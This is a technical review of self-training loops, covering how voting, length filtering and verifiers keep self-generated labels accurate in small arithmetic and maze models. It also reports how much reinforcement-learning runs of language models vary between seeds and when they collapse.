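Language-model experiments often take a vote among several answers from one model, which differ because the model chooses its tokens partly at random. The arithmetic models use greedy decoding, so each one always gives the same answer to a given problem, and a vote needs separate models. Either kind of vote works only if a program can tell whether two answers match. *Semantic Voting* (2025) notes that this restricts majority voting to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

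### How much data the vote discards

Voting can make the labels much more accurate. The five multiplication models averaged 31% on 5-by-6 problems, but when at least four of them agreed on an answer, it was correct 93.3% of the time.

Lee and colleagues point out in a footnote that the actual loop reaches 5-by-6 problems only after several rounds on easier ones. The 93.3% therefore shows what voting can achieve with poor models, not the accuracy of the loop's own labels.

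This accuracy comes at a high price in discarded data. If each of the five models were right on 31% of the problems, independently of the others, the chance that at least four were right on a given problem would be

5 × 0.31⁴ × 0.69 + 0.31⁵ ≈ 3.5%

About 1,700 out of 50,000 problems would get a correct label. Collecting 50,000 correct labels would take about 1.4 million problems and about 7 million answers from the five models.

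The real share depends on how accuracy varies between the models and on whether they solve the same problems. Here are three ways to reach the same average:

| Five models that average 31% | Problems that at least four get right |
|---|---|
| Each at 31%, independent | 3.5% |
| One at 95% and four at 15%, independent | 1.1% |
| Each at 31%, all right on the same problems | 31% |

The large standard deviation across the five models suggests something like the second row, although models also tend to succeed on the same problems, which would raise the share. Voting protects a loop from a bad run, but it can also discard most of the correct labels from a good one, as in the second row, where the best model could label 95% of the problems correctly by itself and almost none of its labels are kept.

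When runs split cleanly into successes and failures, the share of successful runs decides whether a vote can produce any correct labels. Suppose that successful runs are always right and that failing runs give unrelated wrong answers. The chance of having enough successful models is then:

| Share of runs that succeed | One model | All of three models | At least four of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
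| 50% | 50% | 13% | 19% |
| 70% | 70% | 34% | 53% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 98% |

If too few models succeed, the vote keeps almost no answers. This is still safer than an unfiltered loop, which would train on the failing run's labels without warning. An experimenter who sees few answers pass the vote can train more models or choose easier problems.

### When models agree on a wrong answer

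*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual argument for majority voting. If independent voters are each right with a probability above 50%, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. Models with 31% accuracy don't meet this condition. Three or more of the five would be right on only 18% of the problems, which is worse than a single model.

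A filter can work anyway, because it doesn't need a correct majority on every problem. It only needs agreement on a wrong answer to be much rarer than agreement on the right one. This depends on how widely the wrong answers are spread. If the five models are independent and each wrong answer is equally likely, four-of-five voting gives:

| Possible wrong answers | Correct labels among those kept |
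|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 100 | over 99.99% |

Wrong labels made up 6.7% of those that passed the vote, so the models must often make the same mistake. The product of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number has 10 or 11 digits, which leaves billions of possible wrong answers, and models whose mistakes were random and independent would almost never agree on one.

A likely example is skipping a step. Most of the wrong answers in the multiplication loop with voting were too short, and these often lacked one or more steps of the working. Two models that skip the same step and do everything else correctly will write the same wrong answer.

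The problem is worse when failing runs learn the same wrong rule. Voting can remove mistakes that differ between seeds, but not those that the recipe produces in most runs. In Zhao and colleagues' task of turning statements into questions, runs that always moved the first verb all gave the same wrong question. If 80% of runs learned this rule and the rest learned the correct one, at least four models would agree on the wrong question in 74% of groups of five, and on the right one in fewer than 1%.

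### Which parts of training must be separate

Training five models costs about five times as much as training one. To find out which parts of this cost are necessary, Lee and colleagues compared four versions of the multiplication loop. The middle columns count the sets of data that each version needs:

| Version | Initial training sets | New sets per round | Accuracy on larger problems |
|---|---|---|---|
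| One model, no vote, five times as many new problems | 1 | 5 | poor |
| Five models, same self-generated data | 5 | 1 | lower than with separate data |
| Five models, same starting seed, separate self-generated data | 1 | 5 | about the same as full separation |
| Five models, everything separate | 5 | 5 | high |

The first version tests whether voting helps only because the five models together produce more data. The extra unfiltered data made the results worse, so the amount of data doesn't explain the benefit of voting.

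The second version needs less data but makes the models more alike. They learn the same mistakes from the shared labels, so a later vote is less likely to reveal those mistakes. Lee and colleagues suggest that training each model on data it generated itself keeps the models diverse enough for voting to work.

The third version did about as well as the fourth, but it is unclear what its models shared. Lee and colleagues say that they started from the same seed, but also that the two versions differ in their labelled data. If the five models began as identical copies, they would all agree in the first vote, so it would remove nothing. They could diverge only later, by training on different problems. If they shared only the labelled data, they would differ from the start, as the models with identical data and different training seeds did.

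Either way, sharing the initial stage saves little training in a long loop. Each multiplication model trains for 10,000 steps at first and 3,000 in each of 40 later rounds, for a total of 130,000. Training the initial model once instead of five times would save 40,000 of the 650,000 steps that five models need, or about 6%.

The comparison averages results over five models. Models in a voting group influence each other's training data, so they aren't five independent tests of the method. Measuring how reliable voting is would require repeating the whole loop with several separate groups.

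### Discarding short answers

Another filter takes less compute because it needs only one model. Wrong answers to longer problems are often too short, so Lee and colleagues find the longest answer in a batch and discard any that are more than 2 tokens shorter for addition, or more than 10 for multiplication.

The sum of two n-digit numbers has n or n + 1 digits. When the longest answer in the batch has n + 1 digits, the filter discards answers with fewer than n − 1. It therefore keeps answers that are missing one digit, as well as wrong answers of the right length. If every answer in the batch is too short, the filter's threshold will also be too low, because it is based on the longest answer.

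On forward addition, starting from 10 digits, the unfiltered loop deteriorated within ten rounds. With even this rough length filter, the model was still more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

Unlike voting, a length filter can catch a mistake that every run makes, provided the mistake shortens the answer. But it does little when a run writes full-length answers with wrong digits, as in the loop that Shin and colleagues started from 3 to 7 digits.

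Voting and length filtering work best together because they catch different mistakes. Lee and colleagues compared them on multiplication, starting from 5 million problems with operands of up to five digits. By round 7, the loops had trained on self-generated labels for problems of up to 6 by 6 digits. Without filtering, accuracy on 6-by-6 problems was 13.7%. Length filtering raised it, voting raised it more, and the combination made it nearly perfect. With both filters, accuracy was still nearly perfect on 9-by-9 problems at round 31.

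The size of the gain from combining voting with length filtering fits the kinds of errors the models make. If several models skip the same step, their answer can pass the vote, but the length filter can remove it because the missing step makes it much shorter. A full-length answer with a wrong digit can pass the length filter, but four models are less likely to make exactly the same mistake.

### Checking mazes

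For some problems, a program can check an answer without comparing it with another answer. In a maze, it can easily test whether a proposed path follows existing connections and ends at the goal. The mazes in these experiments contain no loops, so any such path that visits no node twice is also the shortest.

Lee and colleagues tested a two-part verifier, which checks that each move is valid and that the path ends at the goal. In one of their example mazes, the correct path from node 2 to node 19 is 2, 97, 70, 73, 75, 19. The answer "2, 97, 19" ends at the goal but fails the move check, because nodes 97 and 19 are not connected. The answer "2, 97, 70, 59" contains only valid moves but ends at node 59 instead of node 19.

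One kind of maze loop kept the mazes at 30 nodes and lengthened the paths from 9 hops by one hop per round. The other kept the paths at 9 hops and enlarged the mazes from 30 nodes by three nodes per round. Each loop started from 5 million mazes with correct answers and added 50,000 self-labelled ones each round.

Without a filter, the labels got worse from round to round in both loops. Voting among three models kept the first loop working up to 30 hops and kept more than 99.7% of the labels correct in the second.

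Verification also worked. Checking the moves helped much more than checking the end point, because the goal is given in the question and a model can end its answer with the right node without finding a path to it. Voting did about as well as the verifier, although it did not use the rules of the maze.

This result is encouraging for tasks that have no verifier, but the case was favourable, because most of the three models' answers must have been right for a unanimous vote to leave enough data. A unanimous vote would discard a correct answer that only one model produced, whereas a verifier can accept it. The verifier would therefore have a much larger advantage on a task where runs differ as much as they do on 5-by-6 multiplication.

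The mazes with longer paths are also easier in one respect, because they give the model fewer chances to take a wrong turn. The program that generates them first lays out the correct path and then attaches the remaining nodes to it. In a 30-node maze, a 9-hop path leaves 20 nodes for side branches, a 20-hop path leaves 9, and a 29-hop path leaves none. The loop that adds nodes doesn't have this weakness, because each round adds more side branches.

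### Problems missing from the filtered data

A filter can leave nearly perfect labels and still omit the problems the model most needs to practise. Shin and colleagues express this with a simple identity. If a filter accepts a share q of the problems, then

overall error = q × (error on accepted problems) + (1 − q) × (error on rejected problems)

In the example of five independent models at 31%, q is about 4%. Even if the next model solved every problem of the accepted kind, that would guarantee very little about its accuracy on the other 96%. The loop then depends on the model generalising from problems the voters could solve to those they couldn't.

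Votes also tend to fail on problems that are hard for the model. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026) reports this for votes among eight attempts by one language model with 4 billion weights. For 9% of the 29,434 problems, no answer appeared in at least half of the attempts. Among the 9,218 problems on which the model was least consistent, the figure was 28%. Part of the difference is automatic, because the researchers selected these problems for low agreement.

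Shin and colleagues found one case in which the gap did little harm and one in which it did a lot. Both cases involved loops that label a long problem by combining a model's answers to shorter ones. For addition, joining the sums of shorter blocks gives a wrong answer when a carry passes from one block to the next. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which join to make 33105 instead of 3405.

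The researchers compared loops with and without a filter that rejects every sum with such a carry:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first round | 60.9% | 2.4% or less |
| Wrong labels, last round | 83.5% | 2.4% or less |
| Final accuracy on 8 to 23 digits | 33.5% | 93.7% |
| Final accuracy on 23 digits | 11.0% | 80.0% |

The filtered training data contained no self-labelled sums with a carry between blocks, but the model learned to solve them. Shin and colleagues suggest that it had learned how to carry by adding within blocks and could do the same at other positions.

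The second task was to find the longest stretch of identical symbols in a string. The researchers joined two strings and used the longer of the two stretches the model had found as the label. This label is wrong if a longer stretch runs across the join, so the filter rejects joined strings where the symbols on either side of the join are the same. As a result, no label contains a stretch longer than those in the initial training data.

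The final model averaged 97.6% on strings of 11 to 83 symbols. But accuracy was close to zero when a stretch across the join was three symbols longer than any stretch in either part. Such strings are rare, so the failure barely affects the average. Voting could create the same kind of gap if the models disagreed on every problem with some rare feature, such as a very long chain of carries. Test sets built around rare features, like Lee and colleagues' test of long carry chains, are therefore important for filtered loops too.

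Building labels from shorter problems also helps when runs differ, because it relies on the model's accuracy at lengths it has already learned rather than on how far a particular run generalises. Shin and colleagues compared this approach with length filtering, using the same two starting models. With labels built from shorter problems, the models reached 23 digits in eight rounds and were at least 97% accurate at every length. The length-filtered loop stalled at nine digits and took about twice the computing time. However, building labels this way works only for problems that someone knows how to split up and put back together.

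### Narrowing the spread during training

Filters deal with bad runs after training. Changing the training itself could make bad runs less common, as Gatmiry and colleagues did for sorting by adjusting the initialisation scale of one layer. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* tests a change to the architecture instead.

The task is to keep a running total, modulo 5, of numbers from 0 to 4 (so 3 + 4 gives 2). The models have three layers that combine attention with a recurrent memory. The memory is a set of angles, which the model rotates as it reads each number. In the baseline model, attention reaches back only five positions. The new design adds a step to the top layer that uses the last 40 proposed updates to adjust the current one by at most 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees).

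The experimenters trained each design with the same seven seeds on sequences of 1 to 40 numbers. They also tried a simpler change, which extends the top layer's ordinary attention to 40 positions. These are the accuracies on the final total, in per cent (mean ± standard deviation between seeds), where guessing would give 20%:

| Design | 40 numbers | 80 numbers | 160 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 69.2 ± 22.4 | 33.3 ± 16.3 |
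| Attention to updates | 99.2 ± 0.4 | 70.8 ± 8.3 | 30.7 ± 15.1 |
| Longer ordinary attention | 99.1 ± 1.2 | 74.8 ± 6.2 | 29.8 ± 14.6 |

At 80 numbers, the new design cut the standard deviation by 63% and left the mean almost unchanged. The simpler change narrowed the spread even more and had a higher mean, so the benefit isn't specific to attending to updates. At 160 numbers, neither changed the spread much.

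The experimenters chose the limit of 0.05 radians partly because it gave a small spread on the first three seeds, which could make the result look better than it is. But the other four seeds show a similar reduction in spread, with a standard deviation at 80 numbers of 25.2 points for the baseline and 9.9 for the new design.

The added step seems to help mainly during training. When the experimenters switched it off in the finished models, accuracy at 80 numbers hardly changed (70.6 ± 8.6%). In another version, they kept the step but stopped training signals from passing back through it to the proposed updates. Mean accuracy fell to 65.3% and the standard deviation rose to 12.4 points. The extra path for training signals appears to account for some but not all of the improvement.

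A smaller spread doesn't always help a self-improvement loop. The baseline runs ranged from 33% to 87% accuracy at 80 numbers, and those with the new design from 62% to 80%. The weakest runs improved, but several strong ones got worse, and even the best run with the new design would have mislabelled a fifth of the problems. Consistent failure also produces a small spread. When the experimenters put the longer ordinary attention in the bottom layer instead of the top one, three seeds averaged 19.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points.

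The experiment doubled the length from 40 numbers to 80, so we also don't know whether either change would help with the small increases in length in a self-improvement loop. Accuracy on 41 or 42 numbers would be more relevant.

### Training on known mistakes

When a program can supply correct answers, a model can also train on the problems it gets wrong. In *Teaching by Failure* (Vejendla, 2025), a transformer answers 50,000 new problems in each of five rounds. A program finds the mistakes, and the model trains on those problems with the correct answers added. Voting instead keeps the problems on which models already agree.

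Vejendla's models started with 10,000 examples of each task, including sums of up to three digits and lists of up to eight numbers. The score measures accuracy across longer problems, with 1 as the maximum. The table gives averages over three seeds, with the variation between them:

| Training | Addition | Sorting | Matching brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial examples only | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.03 |
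| Random new examples | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Fixed order from short to long | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.35 ± 0.05 |
| The model's own mistakes, corrected | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 |

The mistakes changed as training went on. In the first round of addition, 65% were errors with a single carry. By the fourth, these had dropped to 5%, and half of the mistakes were of other kinds, such as a single wrong digit. Training on mistakes was also faster than training on random new examples. On sorting, it took about 5.6 hours to reach a score of 0.25, including the time spent finding the mistakes, compared with 16.5 hours for random examples.

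These scores overstate how far the models generalise beyond their training. The addition test counts any length above three digits as new, but the generator draws longer numbers in later rounds, so the models had already trained on some of those lengths with correct answers. The comparison between ways of choosing examples is still useful, but the method doesn't train models on self-generated labels.

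Training on mistakes did not make the runs more alike either. On addition, the variation between seeds rose from 0.01 to 0.05. It could hardly have been large at first, because every run scored close to zero. But the variation was also no smaller than with a fixed order from short to long. With only three seeds, the experiment could have detected only a very large change in variation.

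## What is known about language models trained on their own answers

Self-training a language model can give disappointing results for reasons unrelated to the seed. Runs of the same recipe may end far apart, but every run may also gain less in each round, or a run may improve and then collapse. One run is enough to show that gains can slow or that a collapse can happen. It takes several runs to find out whether the seed made the difference, and experimenters usually have only a few because training language models is expensive.

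### Gains that slow in every run

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* reports four runs of a whole self-training pipeline, each with a different training seed. The model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, gets two examples of how a piece of text should change and writes a short program to make the same change to other texts. An interpreter then runs the program on examples the model wasn't given, and only programs that pass become training data. This check is exact and takes almost no compute.

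The score is the share of 200 tasks on which at least one of eight attempts passes. The training tasks needed programs with at most three parts. The easy test set has the same limit, and the hard one also includes programs with four parts. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

| Test set | Round | Mean gain of four runs | Standard deviation between runs | Standard deviation when retesting one run |
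|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Easy | 2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Hard | 1 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Hard | 2 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

All four runs slowed down in this way, and none collapsed. The last column comes from testing the models of a single run six times, showing them different examples each time. Retesting changed the measured gains about as much as retraining did, so most of the small differences between the four runs could be measurement noise.

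Repeating the training also showed that the gains on hard tasks were not actually growing, although in a single run their average over the six tests had risen from 3.2 points to 3.9.

The slowdown probably comes from a limit that all four runs share. Self-training made the model better at finding programs it could already write occasionally, but reduced the number of tasks it could solve at all. With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved 53% of the easy tasks and the starting model solved 46%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 61.5% and the starting model solved 68%. The starting model also solved more of the hard tasks with 64 attempts, and both results held in all four runs.

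Seed variation was therefore not the main limit in this experiment. But the experiment covered only two rounds, and the step to four parts was easy. Before self-training, the model already solved several types of four-part task about as often as similar three-part tasks. The arithmetic runs differed most when the next step was easy for some runs and nearly impossible for others.

### A rise and a collapse

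*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes a 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 trained by reinforcement learning to solve programming problems, with a program checking each solution. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

That result came from a single run. Lin's repeated runs used a different schedule, with ten stages of 20 steps, each continuing from where the previous one ended. Five runs of the 7-billion-weight model finished with an average success rate of 11.8%, less than half of what the model scored before training. Five runs of a 3-billion-weight model finished at 4.9%. In every run of the larger model, the success rate fell to less than 30% of the stage's peak by the end of at least one stage.

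However, the falls were smaller than in the single long run, which lost about 80 points. The average stage peaked at 34.3% and ended at 16.6%. About one stage in nine lost more than 30 points, and none lost more than 50. Noise alone would produce part of the average fall, because the peak is the highest of up to twenty noisy measurements and the final value is just one of them.

The size of the damage also depends on the test. After five stages, three runs averaged 12.3% on one set of Python problems, compared with 37.7% for a larger, untrained model with 32 billion weights. On another set, the runs averaged 41.5% and the larger model scored 34.2%. The repeated runs support the claim that this kind of training can do harm, but they don't show that a rise to 81% followed by a fall to zero is typical.

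The results also vary widely between runs. Lin lists final scores of 0.9%, 6.3%, 11.8% and 18.1% for four of the five 7-billion-weight runs. This much variation can easily make a useless method look good. Lin tested a controller that uses the results of earlier stages to choose the next starting checkpoint and training length. With three seeds, it seemed to add 14.1 points. With five, the advantage shrank to about 2 points, because most of it had come from one unusually good run.

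Changing the training method raised the average success rate but didn't prevent collapses. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model make a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Five GRPO runs finished at 20.7% on average, but success still fell by 16.5 points from peak to end in a typical stage. Lin then shortened each stage and continued training from its best checkpoint. Three runs with these changes finished at 28.1%, 22.8% and 0%, and the last of these had been at about 33% one stage earlier.

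### Collapses that all seeds share

Training settings, rather than chance, can determine whether a run collapses. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a faster form of GRPO in which an older copy of the model generates the answers. The copy is replaced after every S updates, and the learning rate η sets the size of each update. In their main experiments with Llama models, training was stable when S × η was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

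With S = 32, a 3-billion-weight model was trained from three seeds at each of eight learning rates. At the four higher rates, all three seeds collapsed at the same recorded point, after 32, 64, 160 or 320 updates depending on the rate. At the four lower rates, all three seeds remained stable for 500 updates. The records can't show differences of less than 32 updates, but the learning rate clearly mattered far more than the seed.

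Runs with different seeds can also all collapse when a model supplies its own labels. A common method samples many answers to each question and rewards those that match the most frequent one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the most frequent answer is wrong much more often on harder benchmarks. Runs that start from the same pretrained model also start with roughly the same wrong majority answers.

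*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on its own majority answers to AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Almost all of these answers were wrong from the start. As training continued, the model's attempts at each question increasingly agreed, until nearly all gave the same answer, while its accuracy fell to zero. This closely resembles the error avalanche in the unfiltered arithmetic loops.

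Sampling more answers per question helps only if the most common answer is right. On an easier competition set, the same paper found that training became steadier as the number of answers per question rose from 16 to 64. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training collapsed earlier with 16 or more answers, both for majority voting and for most rewards based on the model's confidence. A larger sample identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so if that answer is wrong, the model learns the mistake faster.

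*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) proposes a reason why such errors spread from one problem to another. A change that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as a preference for a particular number, can earn reward on all the problems at once, while a change that affects one problem earns it only on that problem. The small addition models' tendency to leave out digits may have spread this way.

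### How much repeated runs differ

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO enough times to measure the spread between runs with some precision. In their main task, Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. In another, it must find the shortest path between two points.

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, also used Countdown, with two to five numbers per problem. The table gives the range of accuracies in both sets of experiments:

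| Model | Task | Runs | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Countdown | 20 | 34.0% | 49.0% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | Countdown | 20 | 37.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Shortest path | 20 | 46% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | Countdown | 8 | 30.2% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Countdown, 2 to 5 numbers | 4 | 7.7% | 47.0% |

Two of Pant and colleagues' four runs failed outright, ending at 7.7%, while the other two reached 43.2% and 47.0%. They call this result bimodal, although two failures in four runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 7% to 93%. None of Feng and colleagues' small models failed outright, perhaps partly because those models had extra supervised training before reinforcement learning, whereas Pant and colleagues started from the standard Llama model.

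The order of the problems also seemed to matter. Pant and colleagues moved gradually from easy problems to hard ones, and the worst of four runs reached 19.2%. When they adjusted the pace to the model's progress, the worst run reached 25.1% and the best 58.9%. All the runs included training on every difficulty in the test, so these results don't measure generalisation to harder problems.

Runs tend to look more alike on standard benchmarks:

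- *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three GRPO runs at each of two model sizes. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.45 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.
- In *WinDOM* (2026), three GRPO runs learned to locate items on a computer screen. They differed by at most 0.9 points on the training type of problem and 0.6 on two outside benchmarks.
- Two runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except one, where the gap was 4.0.
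- *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports three runs of self-training without outside data. The standard deviation was at most 1.2 points on any benchmark, well below the gains.
- *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a margin of ±0.02 for the level at which performance would eventually settle, based on three runs of a recipe designed for stability.

Averaging across benchmarks hides some of the variation. If a model's deviations on six benchmarks were independent, a standard deviation of 0.45 points in the average would mean about 1.1 points on each benchmark. Two or three runs could also easily miss an occasional failure. If one run in ten failed, three runs would all succeed 73% of the time.

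Runs that start from similar weights can still differ a lot. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three supervised fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model, in which changing the seed affected the average score more than any change the experimenters made to the data or recipe.

### Behaviour that training leaves open

Feng and colleagues mainly studied whether a model admits that its answer is wrong. The reward depended only on solving the problem. Across the 20 runs of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown, the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, and its standard deviation was 3.9 times that of accuracy.

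Another experiment suggests that runs vary most in behaviour that training doesn't specify. The models had seen a polite phrase in their earlier training, but nothing in the problems determined when to use it. After reinforcement learning, some runs never used the phrase and others used it up to 90% of the time. When a marker in each problem indicated whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

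This resembles small addition models, where training on sums of up to 40 digits doesn't determine the answers to longer ones. But admitting failure is a different behaviour from solving a harder problem, so Feng and colleagues' results don't show that accuracy on harder problems would vary as much as admissions did.

Even a fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same result. Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data order but divided each batch of examples into different-sized parts for processing. The calculations were mathematically equivalent, but rounding errors depend on the order of addition. Across six such versions, final accuracy ranged from 32.7% to 46.3%. When the researchers also fixed the processing setup, all five repeats matched exactly.

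Penalising changes from the starting model on failed attempts made runs more alike. For the 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 4.8 points to 2.9, and that of admissions from 18.9 to 8.9. It also lowered average accuracy, so part of the smaller spread came from slower learning.

### When correct attempts are rare

Reinforcement learning can produce a sharp split when a model rarely tries the right action. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues examined this in small transformers trained on a text game (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, 2026). In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, it is better to switch tools, but the experimenters made switching rare in the games the models first learned from.

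In 210 GRPO runs, 138 models learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it on all nine, and only 19 were in between. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because no attempt is better than the average. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore counted how many groups should contain at least one successful switch:

expected successful groups = Σᵢ (1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ)

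Here N is the number of attempts per group, and qᵢ is the starting model's chance of switching and winning in one attempt at group i's problem. Over 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

An invented example shows why the size of a group matters. Suppose that training has a budget of 102,400 attempts, that one problem in twenty has a changed lock, and that the model has a 2% chance of a successful switch on those problems:

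| Attempts per group | Groups with a changed lock | Expected successful groups |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 99 |
| 64 | 80 | 58 |
| 256 | 20 | 20 |

The model makes the same number of attempts in each row, but successes after the first in a group add little. In the experiments, when the switch was most frequent, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 and one of ten with groups of 256.

Splitting a limited training budget among several seeds can waste it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues taught the switch successfully in nine of ten attempts when they used the whole budget on one run. When they divided it among eight fresh starts, at least one start succeeded in only three of ten attempts. Each restart discarded the progress the model had made towards learning the action.

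The same mechanism could explain the near-zero runs on Countdown, where Pant and colleagues used groups of four, but nobody has counted the successful groups in those runs. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues warn that the threshold of 35 is specific to their game and training recipe. Their largest model had 85 million weights. They also looked at a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, but it couldn't yet play whole games reliably enough for the same experiment.

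### From small models to language models

Self-training runs of a language model usually start from the same pretrained model, unlike most of the arithmetic runs. Their results can still differ, as they did for the partly reinitialised copies of Qwen2.5.

Language models also usually sample their answers, which gives runs another way to diverge. Feng and colleagues restarted training ten times from the same half-trained model, changing only the later random draws. In the most variable of eight such tests, the final share of failures that the models admitted ranged from 11% to 88% across runs, while accuracy varied much less.

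External checks remove the wrong labels that cause an error avalanche, but they don't prevent every collapse. Lin's models got worse even though a program checked every solution. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the models' behaviour until they lost skills they had started with. Stricter label filtering might not help with this.

Most language tasks also lack a measure of difficulty as exact as the number of digits, which Lee and colleagues could use even with their Llama models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimates a question's difficulty from how well many models answer it. In its experiments, training on easy questions helped less with hard ones as the gap in difficulty grew.

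Results on easy-to-hard generalisation depend on how experimenters define a harder problem. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on short planning problems improved performance on longer ones with almost every training method, and GRPO helped most. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

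Some tasks allow difficulty to be raised in controlled steps. *RLVE* (2025) uses programs that generate problems at adjustable difficulty and check the answers. *h1* (2025) joins school-level mathematics problems into chains, so that each answer feeds into the next problem. After training on chains of up to h problems, the model solves enough chains of h + 1 to keep learning. This is close to the arithmetic loop, except that the rewards depend on known correct answers.

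Before this training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve about 39% of chains of five (0.828⁵ ≈ 0.39). The *h1* results suggest that long chains also require skills that single problems don't, so improving accuracy on single problems isn't enough. Runs could differ in those skills even if they score the same on single problems, much as the sorting models differed on longer lists.

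The small models are useful for finding mechanisms like this, but their failures don't set limits for current frontier models. A 14-million-weight model that fails at 5-by-6 multiplication differs from a frontier system in size, format and training set. Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent, either. Feng and colleagues' eight runs with 32-billion-weight models covered a wider range of accuracies than their 20 runs with 1.5-billion-weight models, although the larger models also started from a different kind of training.
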